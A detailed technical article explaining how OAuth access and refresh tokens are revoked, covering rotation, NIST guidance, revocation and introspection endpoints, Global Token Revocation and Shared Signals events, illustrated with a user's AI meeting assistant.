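1. At 9:00 the assistant renews and receives an access token and a refresh token, R1. At 9:05 a thief copies R1.
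2. At 9:10 the thief presents R1. The issuer returns an access token and a new refresh token, R2, and records that R1 has been replaced.
3. At 10:00 the assistant's access token runs out, and the assistant presents R1. The issuer recognises it as an old token. It can't tell which party is the thief, so it revokes R2 and any other refresh token descended from the same login, often called the token family.
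4. Neither party can renew. Ana has to log in and approve the assistant again.

The thief may still hold a valid access token. If the thief renewed at 9:59, that token works until 10:59. A thief who starts just after the assistant renews can keep access for almost 2*L*, because it takes nearly one lifetime for the assistant to come back and nearly another for the last access token to expire. That is up to two hours with 60-minute tokens and ten minutes with 5-minute tokens. Short access tokens help against a stolen refresh token here because they make the assistant return sooner, which exposes the copy.

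If the assistant renews before the thief does, the thief's first attempt triggers the alarm and yields no new token. But rotation detects the theft only if both parties use the token. If Ana has stopped using the assistant, or the thief has disabled it, nobody presents the old token, and the thief can keep renewing.

Rotation also causes false alarms. Suppose the issuer replaces R1 with R2, but the connection drops before R2 reaches the assistant. The assistant tries R1 again, and the issuer treats the reuse as theft and logs the user out. A million clients refresh 24 million times a day with 60-minute tokens and 288 million times with 5-minute tokens. If one reply in a million goes missing, that causes 24 unnecessary logouts a day in the first case and 288 in the second. False alarms also happen when two copies of the assistant's program share a refresh token and both try to renew it.

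An issuer can avoid most of these by accepting the old token again for a few seconds, although a thief could also use it during that time. Developers can prevent the second kind by letting only one process renew the token.

youngju.dev (2026), a developer's blog, reports that the OAuth 2.1 draft requires rotation for public clients unless the issuer ties the refresh token to a key that the client holds. A public client is a program, such as a phone app, that can't keep a secret from the people who run it. Tying the token to a key is the stronger protection if the device can keep the key safe, because with rotation the thief has some access before the issuer notices.

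### NIST's guidance of September 2026

NIST recommends that access tokens and identity tokens be valid for no more than an hour, and says that services must reject expired ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. The recommendation is in NIST IR 8587, a set of guidelines on protecting tokens that NIST wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September 2026. The guidelines are mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers. Following them is voluntary unless a policy or an agreement makes it mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

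The one-hour limit is a judgement rather than a calculated value. The NIST draft of December 2025 had the same limit but said that a single threshold is "very challenging to pin down" because systems' protections differ so much. It called for shorter lifetimes for riskier resources and suggested single-use access tokens for high-risk applications. It also let organisations adjust the lifetime if they can revoke tokens, detect stolen ones or tie them to a device or key. Microsoft has extended lifetimes the most, to as long as 28 hours for clients and services that can react to a revocation.

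An organisation without any of those protections should therefore treat an hour as the upper limit.

According to Biometric Update, the final report accepts that a system-wide cut-off is not always possible for tokens that services can validate by themselves. The NIST draft was more emphatic, calling it "extremely complicated if not technically impossible" to cut off all of the many access tokens that may be associated with one compromised login. It relied mainly on short-lived access tokens and control over renewal. An issuer that suspects a compromise must be able to end the session, and must refuse the associated refresh tokens until the user has logged in again. The draft also suggested that issuers consider the Token Status List and a proposed standard for global token revocation. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version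 adds references to current and emerging standards for revocation and for sharing security signals.

Revoking access and responding to compromised tokens are among the tasks that cloud providers and customers need to coordinate, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). Under the NIST draft, providers have to tell agencies how far revocation reaches and how it works, and agencies have to assess the risk that remains. It helps to ask a provider how long an access token keeps working at each API after an administrator disables the account.

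The final guidance covers the signed tokens that AI agents use, Infosecurity Magazine reports, but not the wider risks of giving agents access. NIST and CISA are still working on guidelines for those risks.

The draft also asked providers to let customers set token lifetimes. This could greatly reduce the refresh load from short tokens, because an issuer can give different clients different lifetimes. Suppose that 10,000 of its million clients are agents that can change data. If those agents get 5-minute tokens and the rest keep 60-minute ones, the load rises from 278 refreshes a second to about 308. Giving every client 5-minute tokens would raise it to 3,333. The agents would still lose access in any issuer outage longer than five minutes, but the other 990,000 clients would be no worse off than before.

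## Revoking at the issuer and asking it about each token

A client with a five-minute token has to return to the issuer every five minutes, and the issuer can stop it only at those renewals. Two OAuth standards add other opportunities by letting a client tell the issuer to cancel a token early (revocation) and letting an API ask the issuer whether a token is still active (introspection). A revocation request on its own changes only the issuer's records, so how soon access ends depends on how the API checks tokens.

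### The revocation request

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), define an endpoint for these requests, meaning an address at which the issuer accepts them. Suppose that Ana disconnects her calendar in the assistant's settings. The assistant sends its refresh token to the issuer:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: example-issuer
Authorization: Basic (the assistant's encoded ID and secret)
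Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=r1-8f3kq0zt7m&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

If all goes well, the issuer replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
```

The hint only affects where the issuer looks first. If the token isn't there, the issuer has to search its other token types.

Only the client that received a token can revoke it this way. A client that has a secret must authenticate with it, while a public client, such as a phone app, gives its client ID. The issuer then checks that the token belongs to that client. The endpoint therefore suits applications that revoke their own tokens after a logout or an uninstall. Ana's administrator has neither the assistant's secret nor its tokens, so she has to use the issuer's console. However, a security team that finds a phone app's token in a log file can revoke it without the developer's help, because a public client's ID is not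 secret.

Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. When a client revokes a refresh token at an issuer that supports both, the issuer should also invalidate every access token under the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the issuer may also revoke the refresh token. Either request may also end the grant, depending on the issuer's policy. A client that wants to end all its access should therefore send the refresh token. If the issuer can't revoke access tokens, it answers a request to revoke one with the error "unsupported_token_type".

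The issuer also returns 200 for an invalid token. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the client couldn't do anything sensible with an error, and that the token is already useless, which is what the client wanted. This makes a 200 weak evidence that the request revoked anything. A script that accidentally cuts off the token's last character may get a 200 while the real token keeps working. A 503 response is clearer, because it means the service is unavailable and the client must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

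In the standard, Lodderstedt and colleagues call for invalidation to take effect immediately, but they acknowledge that in practice some servers may learn of it before others. They ask developers to keep this delay short, and they forbid the client to use the token after it receives the 200 response. A well-behaved assistant will comply, but the rule won't stop a thief who has a copy of the token, and the standard isn't meant to address theft.

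### What the API doesn't learn

Revoking a JWT at the issuer has no effect on an API that validates JWTs locally. The issuer updates its database and returns 200, but the API never checks that database, so it accepts the token until it expires. This happens even when the issuer supports revoking access tokens and the request specified that exact token.

Lodderstedt and colleagues say that revoking such tokens immediately requires the issuer and the resource server to communicate, for which no standard existed in 2013. They can do so through denylists, pushed events or introspection. With introspection, the API starts the exchange.

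### The introspection request

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662), standardised the question and the answer. The Calendar API receives a token from the assistant and forwards it to the issuer:

```
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: example-issuer
Authorization: Basic (the Calendar API's encoded ID and secret)
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=at-2k9vw4xd1p&token_type_hint=access_token
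```

For a good token, the issuer might return:

```
{
  "active": true,
  "client_id": "meeting-assistant",
  "username": "ana",
  "scope": "calendar.events",
  "sub": "ana-5ba552d67",
  "aud": "calendar-api",
  "iss": "example-issuer",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

Once somebody has revoked the token, the issuer returns:

```
{
  "active": false
}
```

"Active" is the only field the issuer has to include in its response. The other fields carry much the same information as JWT claims. The API still has to check that the token's scope covers the call. An issuer can return different responses to different APIs for the same token, for example by leaving out scopes that don't concern the API making the request.

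The issuer's reply for an inactive token should give no reason. The reply is the same for an expired token, a revoked token, a string that was never a token, and a valid token that the API isn't allowed to ask about. This keeps the issuer's records private, but the API's logs can't show whether a client lost access through revocation or expiry, so an investigator needs the issuer's logs to find out. The API has to authenticate because otherwise anyone could submit random strings until one turned out to be active.

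The issuer decides what counts as active. Richer requires it to run every check that applies, and lists expiry, start time, revocation, signature and whether the token is meant for the API that asked, but not the status of the user's account. If an issuer disables Ana's account without marking her tokens as revoked, it could go on returning "true" for them, and the API couldn't tell. Before relying on introspection to catch disabled accounts, it is worth disabling a test account and introspecting one of its tokens.

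Introspection works for JWTs as well as opaque tokens. An API can check a JWT's signature and expiry time itself, reject forged and expired tokens without a request to the issuer, and then ask the issuer about the rest.

### How much a cache saves

Suppose an API handles 5,000 requests a second from 20,000 active tokens, so each token arrives every four seconds on average. Without a cache, the API sends the issuer 5,000 introspection requests a second. If the tokens last an hour, renewing them adds fewer than six requests a second.

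With a 30-second cache, the API asks about each token at most once every 30 seconds, or at most 20,000/30 ≈ 667 lookups a second, but a revoked token may keep working for up to 30 seconds. Richer warns that someone may revoke a token while the API is still relying on the stored answer, and he requires designers to weigh that risk against the load. An API must never keep an answer past the token's expiry time, and very sensitive systems can do without a cache.

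The real load is a little under the ceiling. After a cached answer runs out, the API doesn't ask again until the token's next call. If *N* equally busy tokens produce *R* calls a second at random times, and the cache keeps answers for *c* seconds, then

lookups a second = *N* / (*c* + *N*/*R*)

which gives 20,000/34 ≈ 588 here.

This assumes that all the API's servers share one cache. If 20 servers each keep their own cache and requests reach them at random, each server sees a given token only every 80 seconds on average, so the stored answer has usually expired before the token's next request to that server. The total is then about 3,636 lookups a second, and the 30-second cache reduces the load by only about a quarter.

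| Cache time | Most lookups a second, shared cache | Average, shared cache | Average, 20 separate caches | Late calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 4,000 | 2,222 | 4,706 | Up to 10 |
| 30 seconds | 667 | 588 | 3,636 | Up to 60 |
| 60 seconds | 333 | 313 | 2,857 | Up to 120 |
| 10 minutes | 33 | 33 | 588 | Up to 1,200 |

The figures in the last column apply when a revocation reaches all of the issuer's own servers instantly. If it takes seven seconds to reach one of them, the API could query that server during that time, receive "true" and store that answer for another 30 seconds, making the delay up to 37 seconds.

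A 30-second cache puts about the same load on the issuer as 30-second tokens would, since 20,000 clients renewing every 30 seconds also make 667 requests a second. But with the cache, clients keep their one-hour tokens and don't need any changes, and small clock errors don't matter much.

An API can also use the cache for only some calls. If 5% of requests change data and the API asks the issuer about the token for each of those, that adds 250 lookups a second to the 667. Ana's assistant could then read appointments for up to 30 seconds after a revocation, but it couldn't move any.

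### When the issuer doesn't answer

"OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection" doesn't specify what an API should do when the issuer doesn't reply. The API can either refuse the request (fail closed) or serve it anyway (fail open).

When the issuer is unreachable, an API must reject any opaque token it hasn't seen before, because otherwise it would have to accept any random string. For tokens it has already checked, it can keep using the stored answers for longer than usual. With JWTs, it can fall back on checking the signature and expiry time, but this effectively switches off revocation until the issuer is reachable again.

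If the API fails closed, any outage at the issuer also becomes an outage at the API. With a 30-second cache, the last cached answers expire 30 seconds after the issuer stops responding. At 5,000 requests a second, a ten-minute outage would mean nearly three million refusals. If the API validated hour-long JWTs locally instead, the same outage would cut off only about one in six clients. The API also needs a short time limit on each lookup. Without a cache, a two-second limit would leave 10,000 requests waiting at any moment, enough to bring down some servers before they refuse any requests.

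A compromise is to let the API use an old "true" for up to, say, five more minutes if the issuer doesn't answer. A revoked token could then work for up to five and a half minutes, for instance if the issuer records the revocation just after a lookup and goes down before the next one. The same can happen if the administrator can reach the issuer but the API can't. A thief who can break the API's connection to the issuer could cause this deliberately. For an agent that sends payments or deletes files, refusing the call is probably better, since the work can usually wait until the issuer is back.

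Whichever rule the API follows, it shouldn't treat every failed lookup as an outage. A 401 response means the issuer has rejected the API's own credentials, perhaps because its secret has expired. An API that fails open in this case without a time limit would ignore revocations until somebody noticed, and users wouldn't report the problem because their requests would still succeed.

### Opaque outside, JWT inside

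A company with many internal services can put the lookup in one place. Curity, which sells identity software, calls this the phantom token approach, and Curity's *Implementing the Phantom Token Approach Using OAuth Introspection* recommends it for most organisations. It works like this, following Curity's *Phantom Token Pattern*:

1. The issuer gives the client an opaque token.
2. The client sends the token with its request. The request arrives at a gateway, a server through which all outside traffic enters.
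3. The gateway sends the token to the introspection endpoint and gets back a JWT with the same permissions.
4. The gateway replaces the opaque token with the JWT and passes the request on. Each internal service checks the JWT by itself.

If one request passes through six internal services, the issuer still answers only one lookup. The client never sees the JWT, so it can't read any personal data in it. The check depends on every request coming through the gateway, because someone who copies a JWT from an internal log and can reach a service directly avoids the lookup.

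The delay now has two parts. Suppose the gateway stores each JWT for 30 seconds and the JWT lasts two minutes. If the administrator revokes the opaque token just after a lookup, the gateway lets the assistant's calls through for another 30 seconds, but the internal services accept the JWT for the full two minutes. An ordinary call finishes long before then, so the difference matters mainly for jobs that wait in a queue. It matters much more if the issuer gives the JWT the same one-hour expiry as the opaque token.

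A gateway's cache settings can undo much of the benefit of asking the issuer about each token. Zuplo's gateway add-on for this pattern stores the introspection response for 600 seconds by default, so a revoked agent making two calls a second could make up to 1,200 more calls.

Curity's *How Should You Serve Your Access Tokens* describes the split token, a variant that avoids the lookup. The issuer creates a JWT, gives the client only its signature, and sends the header and claims to the gateway's cache. When the client presents the signature, the gateway finds the other half and reassembles the JWT. This is faster, but the gateway no longer checks each token with the issuer. To revoke a token early, the issuer has to get every gateway with a copy of the header and claims to delete it.

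### One command for all of a user's tokens

Neither endpoint helps an employer cut Ana off from software that other companies run. Suppose she logs in to a chat service through her employer's identity provider, the system that checks employees' logins. The chat service's own issuer then gives her phone an access token and a refresh token. If the employer disables Ana's account at the identity provider, her phone still holds both tokens.

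Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes an endpoint for this situation. The identity provider, or a security tool, names the user instead of a token:

```
POST /global-token-revocation HTTP/1.1
Host: example-chat
Authorization: Bearer (a JWT signed by the identity provider)
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "opaque",
    "id": "ana-5ba552d67"
  }
}
```

The chat service's issuer replies:

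```
HTTP/1.1 204 No Content
```

The issuer must then revoke all of Ana's refresh tokens and make her log in again before issuing new tokens. It should also invalidate her access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this may not be feasible with JWTs. The issuer can report success without invalidating them.

An older standard, OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout, also lets an identity provider log a user out without involving the browser. But Parecki notes that the standard advises against revoking refresh tokens that allow offline access. Software that works overnight, as Ana's assistant does, depends on those tokens, so it could keep its access after the logout.

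Someone who stole the identity provider's credential could use this command to log out the whole company. The draft therefore recommends a signed JWT that is valid for only five minutes and names the exact endpoint. It also recommends credentials that work only for one customer's users.

The 204 means the issuer has accepted the request and begun the work, but some servers may still accept Ana's tokens at that point. If a security team needs to know when the work is finished, the issuer can optionally send a "session revoked" event back to the caller after it has revoked all her tokens. The draft makes revoking access tokens optional but doesn't say whether the event has to wait for JWTs that the issuer can't revoke. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the event covers only the issuer's side. The issuer can send it without confirmation from the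 gateways that hold copies of a permission, or evidence that changes have stopped.

The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Its latest version, 06, is dated 24 February 2026 and expired at the end of August without a replacement. Companies have deployed the idea anyway, mostly around Okta, the identity company where Parecki works. Okta calls its version Universal Logout.

Okta's *Build Universal Logout for your app* tells developers to revoke refresh tokens and session cookies, and says they needn't revoke access tokens. It first says that a success response means the app is attempting the logout, but later says it means the user is logged out. The first reading is safer. The guide also identifies the user in a field called "subject", as early versions of the draft did. Version 03 renamed the field "sub_id", so an endpoint that follows only the latest version might reject Okta's requests.

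Auth0, which belongs to Okta, built its endpoint on version 02. Auth0's *Universal Logout* says the request ends the user's Auth0 sessions and revokes refresh tokens, but an app that relies on refresh tokens keeps access until its current access token expires. With Auth0's default lifetime of 24 hours, Ana could still be using such an app the next morning. Axonius' *Configuring Okta Universal Logout* says that Axonius, a security product, will end all of a user's active sessions when Okta sends the signal, but doesn't mention tokens.

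For many large applications, Okta uses the application's own interface rather than the draft's endpoint. Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* lists 16 entries under full support, including Slack, Salesforce and Zoom. Microsoft 365 and ten other Microsoft products have partial support, which means Okta revokes only their refresh tokens, so the user stays signed in until the access tokens expire or the user signs out.

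Even full support doesn't guarantee that Ana's assistant will stop. The list's PagerDuty entry refers to deleting "all OAuth delegations", but its Google Workspace entry refers to a Google method called "users.signOut". Ending a Google browser session doesn't by itself stop a Google refresh token, so after triggering Universal Logout, the administrator should also remove the assistant's grant at Google.

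## Sending revocation events between systems

A Global Token Revocation request is an instruction to one service to end a user's access. With the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), an identity provider (the transmitter) instead reports what has changed, and each service that gets the report (a receiver) decides how to respond. The report is a security event token, a small JWT that describes a change such as a revoked session. The receiver doesn't have to ask about every token, as it would with introspection, but one missed event can leave access in place for weeks.

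Suppose Ana's assistant also posts messages in the chat service she uses at work. The chat service's issuer renews the assistant's tokens without checking with her employer. When Ana leaves the company, the identity provider can cut off the assistant's access there only if it notifies the chat service.

### Setting up a stream

A stream carries events from one transmitter to one receiver. The chat service would set one up with the identity provider as follows, using the interface that Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025) define in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*.

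1. The chat service fetches the identity provider's configuration from a standard path, "/.well-known/ssf-configuration". This document gives the addresses for the later steps, the delivery methods on offer and the location of the public keys that verify events. The chat service checks that the issuer named in the document is exactly the one it meant to contact.
2. It asks the identity provider to create a stream, and says which event types it wants and how it wants to receive them.
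3. The identity provider replies with the stream's ID and a list called "events_delivered", which contains the event types it will actually send.
4. The chat service adds subjects, meaning the users, devices or groups it wants to hear about.
5. It asks for a verification event and includes a random string in the request. The identity provider has to send the same string back over the stream, which shows that delivery works.
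6. When something happens to one of the subjects, the identity provider sends a signed event.

The request in step 2 might look like this. Each event type is really a full web address, shortened here.

```
POST /ssf/stream HTTP/1.1
Host: example-idp
Authorization: Bearer (the chat service's access token)

{
  "delivery": {
    "method": "urn:ietf:rfc:8935",
    "endpoint_url": "(where the chat service accepts events)"
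  },
  "events_requested": [
    "(CAEP address)/session-revoked",
    "(CAEP address)/credential-change",
    "(RISC address)/account-disabled"
  ]
}
```

If the identity provider doesn't support account-disabled, it leaves that type out of "events_delivered" and creates the stream anyway, without returning an error. A chat service that doesn't read the list would wait for events that never come.

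Step 4 is not always reliable. Some transmitters include every relevant subject by default and others include none, and a transmitter that doesn't declare its default may do either. A transmitter may also return a 200 response to a request to add Ana and then send nothing about her, for instance because it isn't allowed to share her data. Tulshibagwale and colleagues permit this partly because an accurate error would reveal who has an account. The only way to be sure that events about employees arrive is to disable a test account and check that the event is received.

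The transmitter may also set an inactivity timeout, after which it can pause, disable or delete the stream. With push delivery, only calls to the stream's management interface count as activity, so a chat service that promptly accepts every pushed event but never calls that interface could still lose its stream. The standard requires the transmitter to send a notice before pausing or disabling a stream, but not before deleting one for inactivity. Periodically requesting a verification event resets the timer and tests delivery.

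### One session-revoked event

At 9:10 on 7 October 2026, the employer's personnel system records that Ana has left, and a policy at the identity provider ends her sessions. The identity provider then sends the chat service the event below, shown here in decoded form. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) define this event type in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP).

```
{
  "typ": "secevent+jwt",
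  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "idp-key-3"
}
{
  "iss": "example-idp",
  "jti": "5f0c1e7a94d24b0e8f6b",
  "iat": 1791364203,
  "aud": "example-chat",
  "txn": "leaver-4471",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "example-idp",
      "sub": "ana-5ba552d67"
    },
    "tenant": {
      "format": "opaque",
      "id": "anas-employer"
    }
  },
  "events": {
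    "(CAEP address)/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1791364200,
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Employment ended" },
      "reason_user": { "en": "Your employer has ended this session." }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| typ | Marks the JWT as a security event, so that a server doesn't mistake it for an access token |
| alg, kid | The signing algorithm, and which of the transmitter's keys verifies the signature |
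| iss | The transmitter, which must match the issuer in the stream's configuration |
| jti | The identifier of this event |
| iat | When the transmitter created the event, 9:10:03 |
| aud | The receiver the event is meant for |
| txn | The underlying cause; other events with the same cause can share this value |
| sub_id | Whom the event is about: Ana, as a member of her employer's tenant (its area within a shared service) |
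| events | The event type and its details |
| event_timestamp | When the revocation happened, 9:10:00 |
| initiating_entity | What set off the revocation, here an automatic policy |
| reason_admin, reason_user | Explanations for administrators and for Ana, each labelled with its language |

The subject determines how much the event covers. This event applies to all of Ana's sessions under her employer's tenant. Adding a "session" entry to the subject would limit it to one login, and adding a "device" entry would limit it to her laptop.

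The two times let the receiver measure how long the transmitter took to create the event, which here is three seconds. In Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's own session-revoked samples, the gap is 168 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, but CAEP sets no maximum, so a transmitter that took three minutes would comply.

CAEP is meant for access by "shared human or robotic users", and Tulshibagwale and colleagues also allow events about "human or robotic principals". If the assistant had its own account with the identity provider, an event could therefore name the assistant instead of Ana. The transmitter could also add an "application" entry to Ana's subject, so that the event covered only her use of the assistant. If the transmitter declares that entry critical, a chat service whose software can't process it must discard the whole event, so the assistant would keep its access. If the entry isn't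 critical, such a service only has to do its best with it, and might log Ana out of everything.

CAEP also leaves it unclear whether this event should stop the assistant at all. The event is about sessions, but the assistant's tokens come from a grant that Ana approved during a session. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale don't say whether the chat service should cancel such a grant. The service could reasonably respond by ending only Ana's browser sessions and leaving her grants in place.

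### CAEP and RISC

SSF carries two groups of event types because they started as separate projects. RISC (Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination) is for attacks that spread between one person's accounts. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* gives the example of a criminal who breaks into someone's email and uses it to reset passwords elsewhere. CAEP began with a Google blog post and is for logins that last several days, during which the user's location, device or employer may change. Its developers later joined the same working group. RISC events mostly report what has happened to an account, while CAEP events report changes during a session.

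CAEP has eight event types:

| CAEP event | What a receiver can use it for |
|---|---|
| session-revoked | Ending the matching sessions |
| token-claims-change | Replacing an outdated claim in a token, such as the user's role |
| credential-change | Reacting when someone adds, changes, revokes or deletes a password, certificate or security key |
| assurance-level-change | Adjusting access after a user logs in by a stronger or weaker method |
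| device-compliance-change | Blocking a laptop or phone that no longer meets the employer's rules |
| session-established | Keeping a list of sessions and noticing unexpected logins |
| session-presented | Noticing unusual activity in an existing session |
| risk-level-change | Tightening or relaxing access when a user's or device's risk rating changes |

Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues (2025) list 14 in *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0*:

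| RISC event | What a receiver can use it for |
|---|---|
| account-credential-change-required | Checking an account whose owner had to change a password elsewhere |
| account-purged | Removing access linked to a permanently deleted account |
| account-disabled | Suspending access; the event may give hijacking as the reason |
| account-enabled | Restoring access after a suspension |
| identifier-changed | Updating a user's email address or phone number |
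| identifier-recycled | Unlinking an address or number that now belongs to someone else |
| credential-compromise | Forcing a reset after a password or other credential has leaked |
| recovery-activated | Watching an account while someone is recovering it |
| recovery-information-changed | Distrusting a recovery address that somebody has just replaced |
| opt-in | Recording that a user takes part in RISC |
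| opt-out-initiated | Recording a request to leave, while events continue for a time |
| opt-out-cancelled | Recording that the user has withdrawn that request |
| opt-out-effective | Recording that events about the user have stopped |
| sessions-revoked | Ending all of a user's sessions; new software must use CAEP's session-revoked instead |

The delay before an opt-out takes effect prevents a hijacker from breaking into an account and immediately switching off the warnings.

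Neither table has an event for a revoked access token, refresh token or grant. SSF lets a subject identify a JWT by its issuer and jti, which is what an API needs for a denylist entry. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale use that format in samples of token-claims-change, but not in samples of session-revoked. The identity provider and the chat service could agree to treat a session-revoked event about a JWT as an instruction to add it to a denylist, but other companies' software might not treat it that way.

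### Push and poll

With push delivery, the transmitter sends an HTTP request for each event. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues, RFC 8935) requires the receiver to check that it can parse the event, that the event is authentic and intended for it, that it accepts events from the issuer, and that it accepts this event from the transmitter. The receiver stores the event and returns a 202 if every check passes, or returns a 400 with an error code if one fails.

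With polling, the receiver asks for events. This suits a receiver behind a firewall that blocks incoming requests, and it is also what a transmitter must assume if the receiver doesn't specify a method. Under *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (RFC 8936), by the same group, the transmitter returns a batch of events, each labelled with its jti. The receiver's next request lists the jti of each event it has accepted under "ack" and any faulty ones under "setErrs":

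```
POST /events HTTP/1.1
Host: example-idp
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "ack": ["5f0c1e7a94d24b0e8f6b"],
  "returnImmediately": false
}
```

If "returnImmediately" is set to false, the transmitter holds the request open until it has an event or a timeout passes. This is called long polling, and it delivers events about as quickly as push. With short polling, the transmitter answers each request immediately, even if there is nothing new. If the receiver polls once a minute, an event waits up to 60 seconds, or 30 on average, so an assistant making two calls a second could make up to 120 more before the receiver gets the event.

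Push can be slow when an employer has to revoke many sessions at once, because each event needs its own request. If a request takes a tenth of a second and the identity provider sends them one after another, the last of 10,000 events arrives almost 17 minutes after the first. Sending 20 requests in parallel cuts that to 50 seconds. The draft *Push-Based Delivery For Multiple Security Event Tokens (SET) Using HTTP* (Deshpande and Parecki, 2026) proposes putting several events in one request. If the employer wants to end everybody's sessions, it could also use a single event that names only the tenant.

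### Why a 202 doesn't mean access has ended

A 202 means that the receiver has validated and stored the event. Backman and colleagues tell receivers to send it immediately and do any further work afterwards, so that the transmitter isn't kept waiting. Polling receivers should likewise acknowledge an event before they act on it, where possible. Suppose the chat service handles Ana's event like this:

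| Time | What happens | Assistant's calls since 9:10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10:00 | The identity provider ends Ana's sessions | 0 |
| 9:10:03 | It creates the event | 6 |
| 9:10:04 | The chat service stores the event and returns a 202 | 8 |
| 9:10:40 | A background job reads the event and cancels the assistant's tokens | 80 |

The identity provider's log shows a delay of four seconds, but the actual delay was 40 seconds, and 72 of the 80 calls came after the acknowledgement. The log would look the same if the background job had failed.

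With either push or poll delivery, a receiver can't use the acknowledgement to report whether it ended the session. RFC 8936 limits the errors in a poll request to problems with parsing and validating the event, and the error codes for push cover the same kinds of problem.

The receiver isn't obliged to act on an event. Both delivery standards state that security event tokens "are not commands" and that receivers may ignore events that aren't of interest to them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether an event is only information or something the receiver must enforce. An employer that needs the chat service to stop the assistant therefore has to put that requirement in the contract, along with a time limit and the tokens it covers.

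As with Global Token Revocation, the chat service could send back a session-revoked event when it has finished, but here it would transmit the event over a second stream. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale suggest something similar for logins, with a service reporting each new session to the identity provider.

### Events about the wrong person, or no event at all

The transmitter and the receiver may use different identifiers for Ana. The identity provider uses "ana-5ba552d67", while the chat service may use her email address. SSF treats two simple subjects as a match only if they are identical, so a chat service that adds Ana's email address to a stream might receive no events about her if the identity provider's events use her account ID. When events do arrive, SSF leaves the receiver to find the right local account.

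The safest identifier is usually the pair of issuer and user ID that the chat service received when Ana logged in. Email addresses change, and a company may give an old address to a new employee. If the chat service doesn't update its records, a late event about the previous owner could log out the new employee.

Lost events are a more serious problem. A transmitter may never find out whether a push arrived, because the connection can fail before the 202 response reaches it. Backman and colleagues leave it to implementers whether to resend the event, assume that it arrived or set it aside for a person to examine. With polling, a transmitter may discard events that go uncollected for too long. It should keep events while a stream is paused, but it may discard those too, and it keeps none while a stream is disabled. A receiver isn't guaranteed to get an event again after acknowledging it, so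 a chat service that loses its stored events in a crash may be unable to recover them.

A server that misses a denylist update gets the complete list at its next download, but an event stream carries only changes, and SSF gives the receiver no way to request missed events or the current state of every session. A lost event can also let access continue after the current access token expires. If the chat service never receives the event reporting that Ana has left, its issuer keeps renewing the assistant's tokens, so with a 90-day refresh token, access could continue for three months or more.

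Verification events help the receiver notice a broken stream. If the chat service requests one every minute and raises an alarm when none arrives within 30 seconds, it finds out about a failure within about 90 seconds. The transmitter can refuse requests that come more often than its published minimum interval. A successful verification proves that the stream works now, but not that every earlier event arrived. After an interruption, the chat service would have to compare its active users with the employer's directory or make everyone from that employer log in again. Requiring a fresh login every day or so limits the damage from unnoticed lost events, provided the service also stops renewing tokens for people who don't log in. That would interrupt an assistant that works while its user is on holiday.

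Someone who can forge session-revoked events can log out a whole company. Forged account-enabled or risk-level-change events could be worse, because a receiver might restore access in response. RFC 8935 allows unsigned events if the receiver can authenticate the sender's connection. But the connection can't authenticate an event after the receiver has stored it or passed it to another system, so signatures are the better choice for revocation.

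If the chat service has many corporate customers, each with its own identity provider, another customer's provider could send a validly signed event that names Ana's email address. The chat service therefore has to check that the transmitter is entitled to report on this user, as well as verify the signature. The last check in the push standard is for this purpose, but Backman and colleagues don't prescribe how to do it.

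An attacker could also replay a genuine event, because SSF forbids an expiry time in security event tokens. (The ban helps keep servers from confusing them with other JWTs.) Suppose a false alarm ended Ana's sessions and she logged in again at 9:30. A second copy of the 9:10 event shouldn't end her new session. The chat service can prevent this by ending only sessions that began before the event's "event_timestamp", as with an issued-before time. This also makes it harmless for a transmitter to send an event twice, which transmitters may do.

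### Who sends and receives these events

The OpenID Foundation approved SSF, CAEP and RISC as final specifications on 2 September 2025. The Foundation reported that 111 of its 433 members voted, or 25.6%, above the 20% quorum. Final status means the text won't change and implementers get some protection from patent claims.

Six weeks later, developers tested their software against the final texts at a conference in California. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) counts eight organisations, although two of the implementations belonged to one company, SGNL. Google, Jamf and Omnissa passed as transmitters, and Okta and one of SGNL's products passed as both transmitters and receivers. All five used push. The other participants were IBM, SailPoint and SGNL's free testing site. The co-chair of the working group, who was also SGNL's chief technology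 officer, called the implementations "production ready". The published results don't include whether any receiver ended a session or how quickly it did so.

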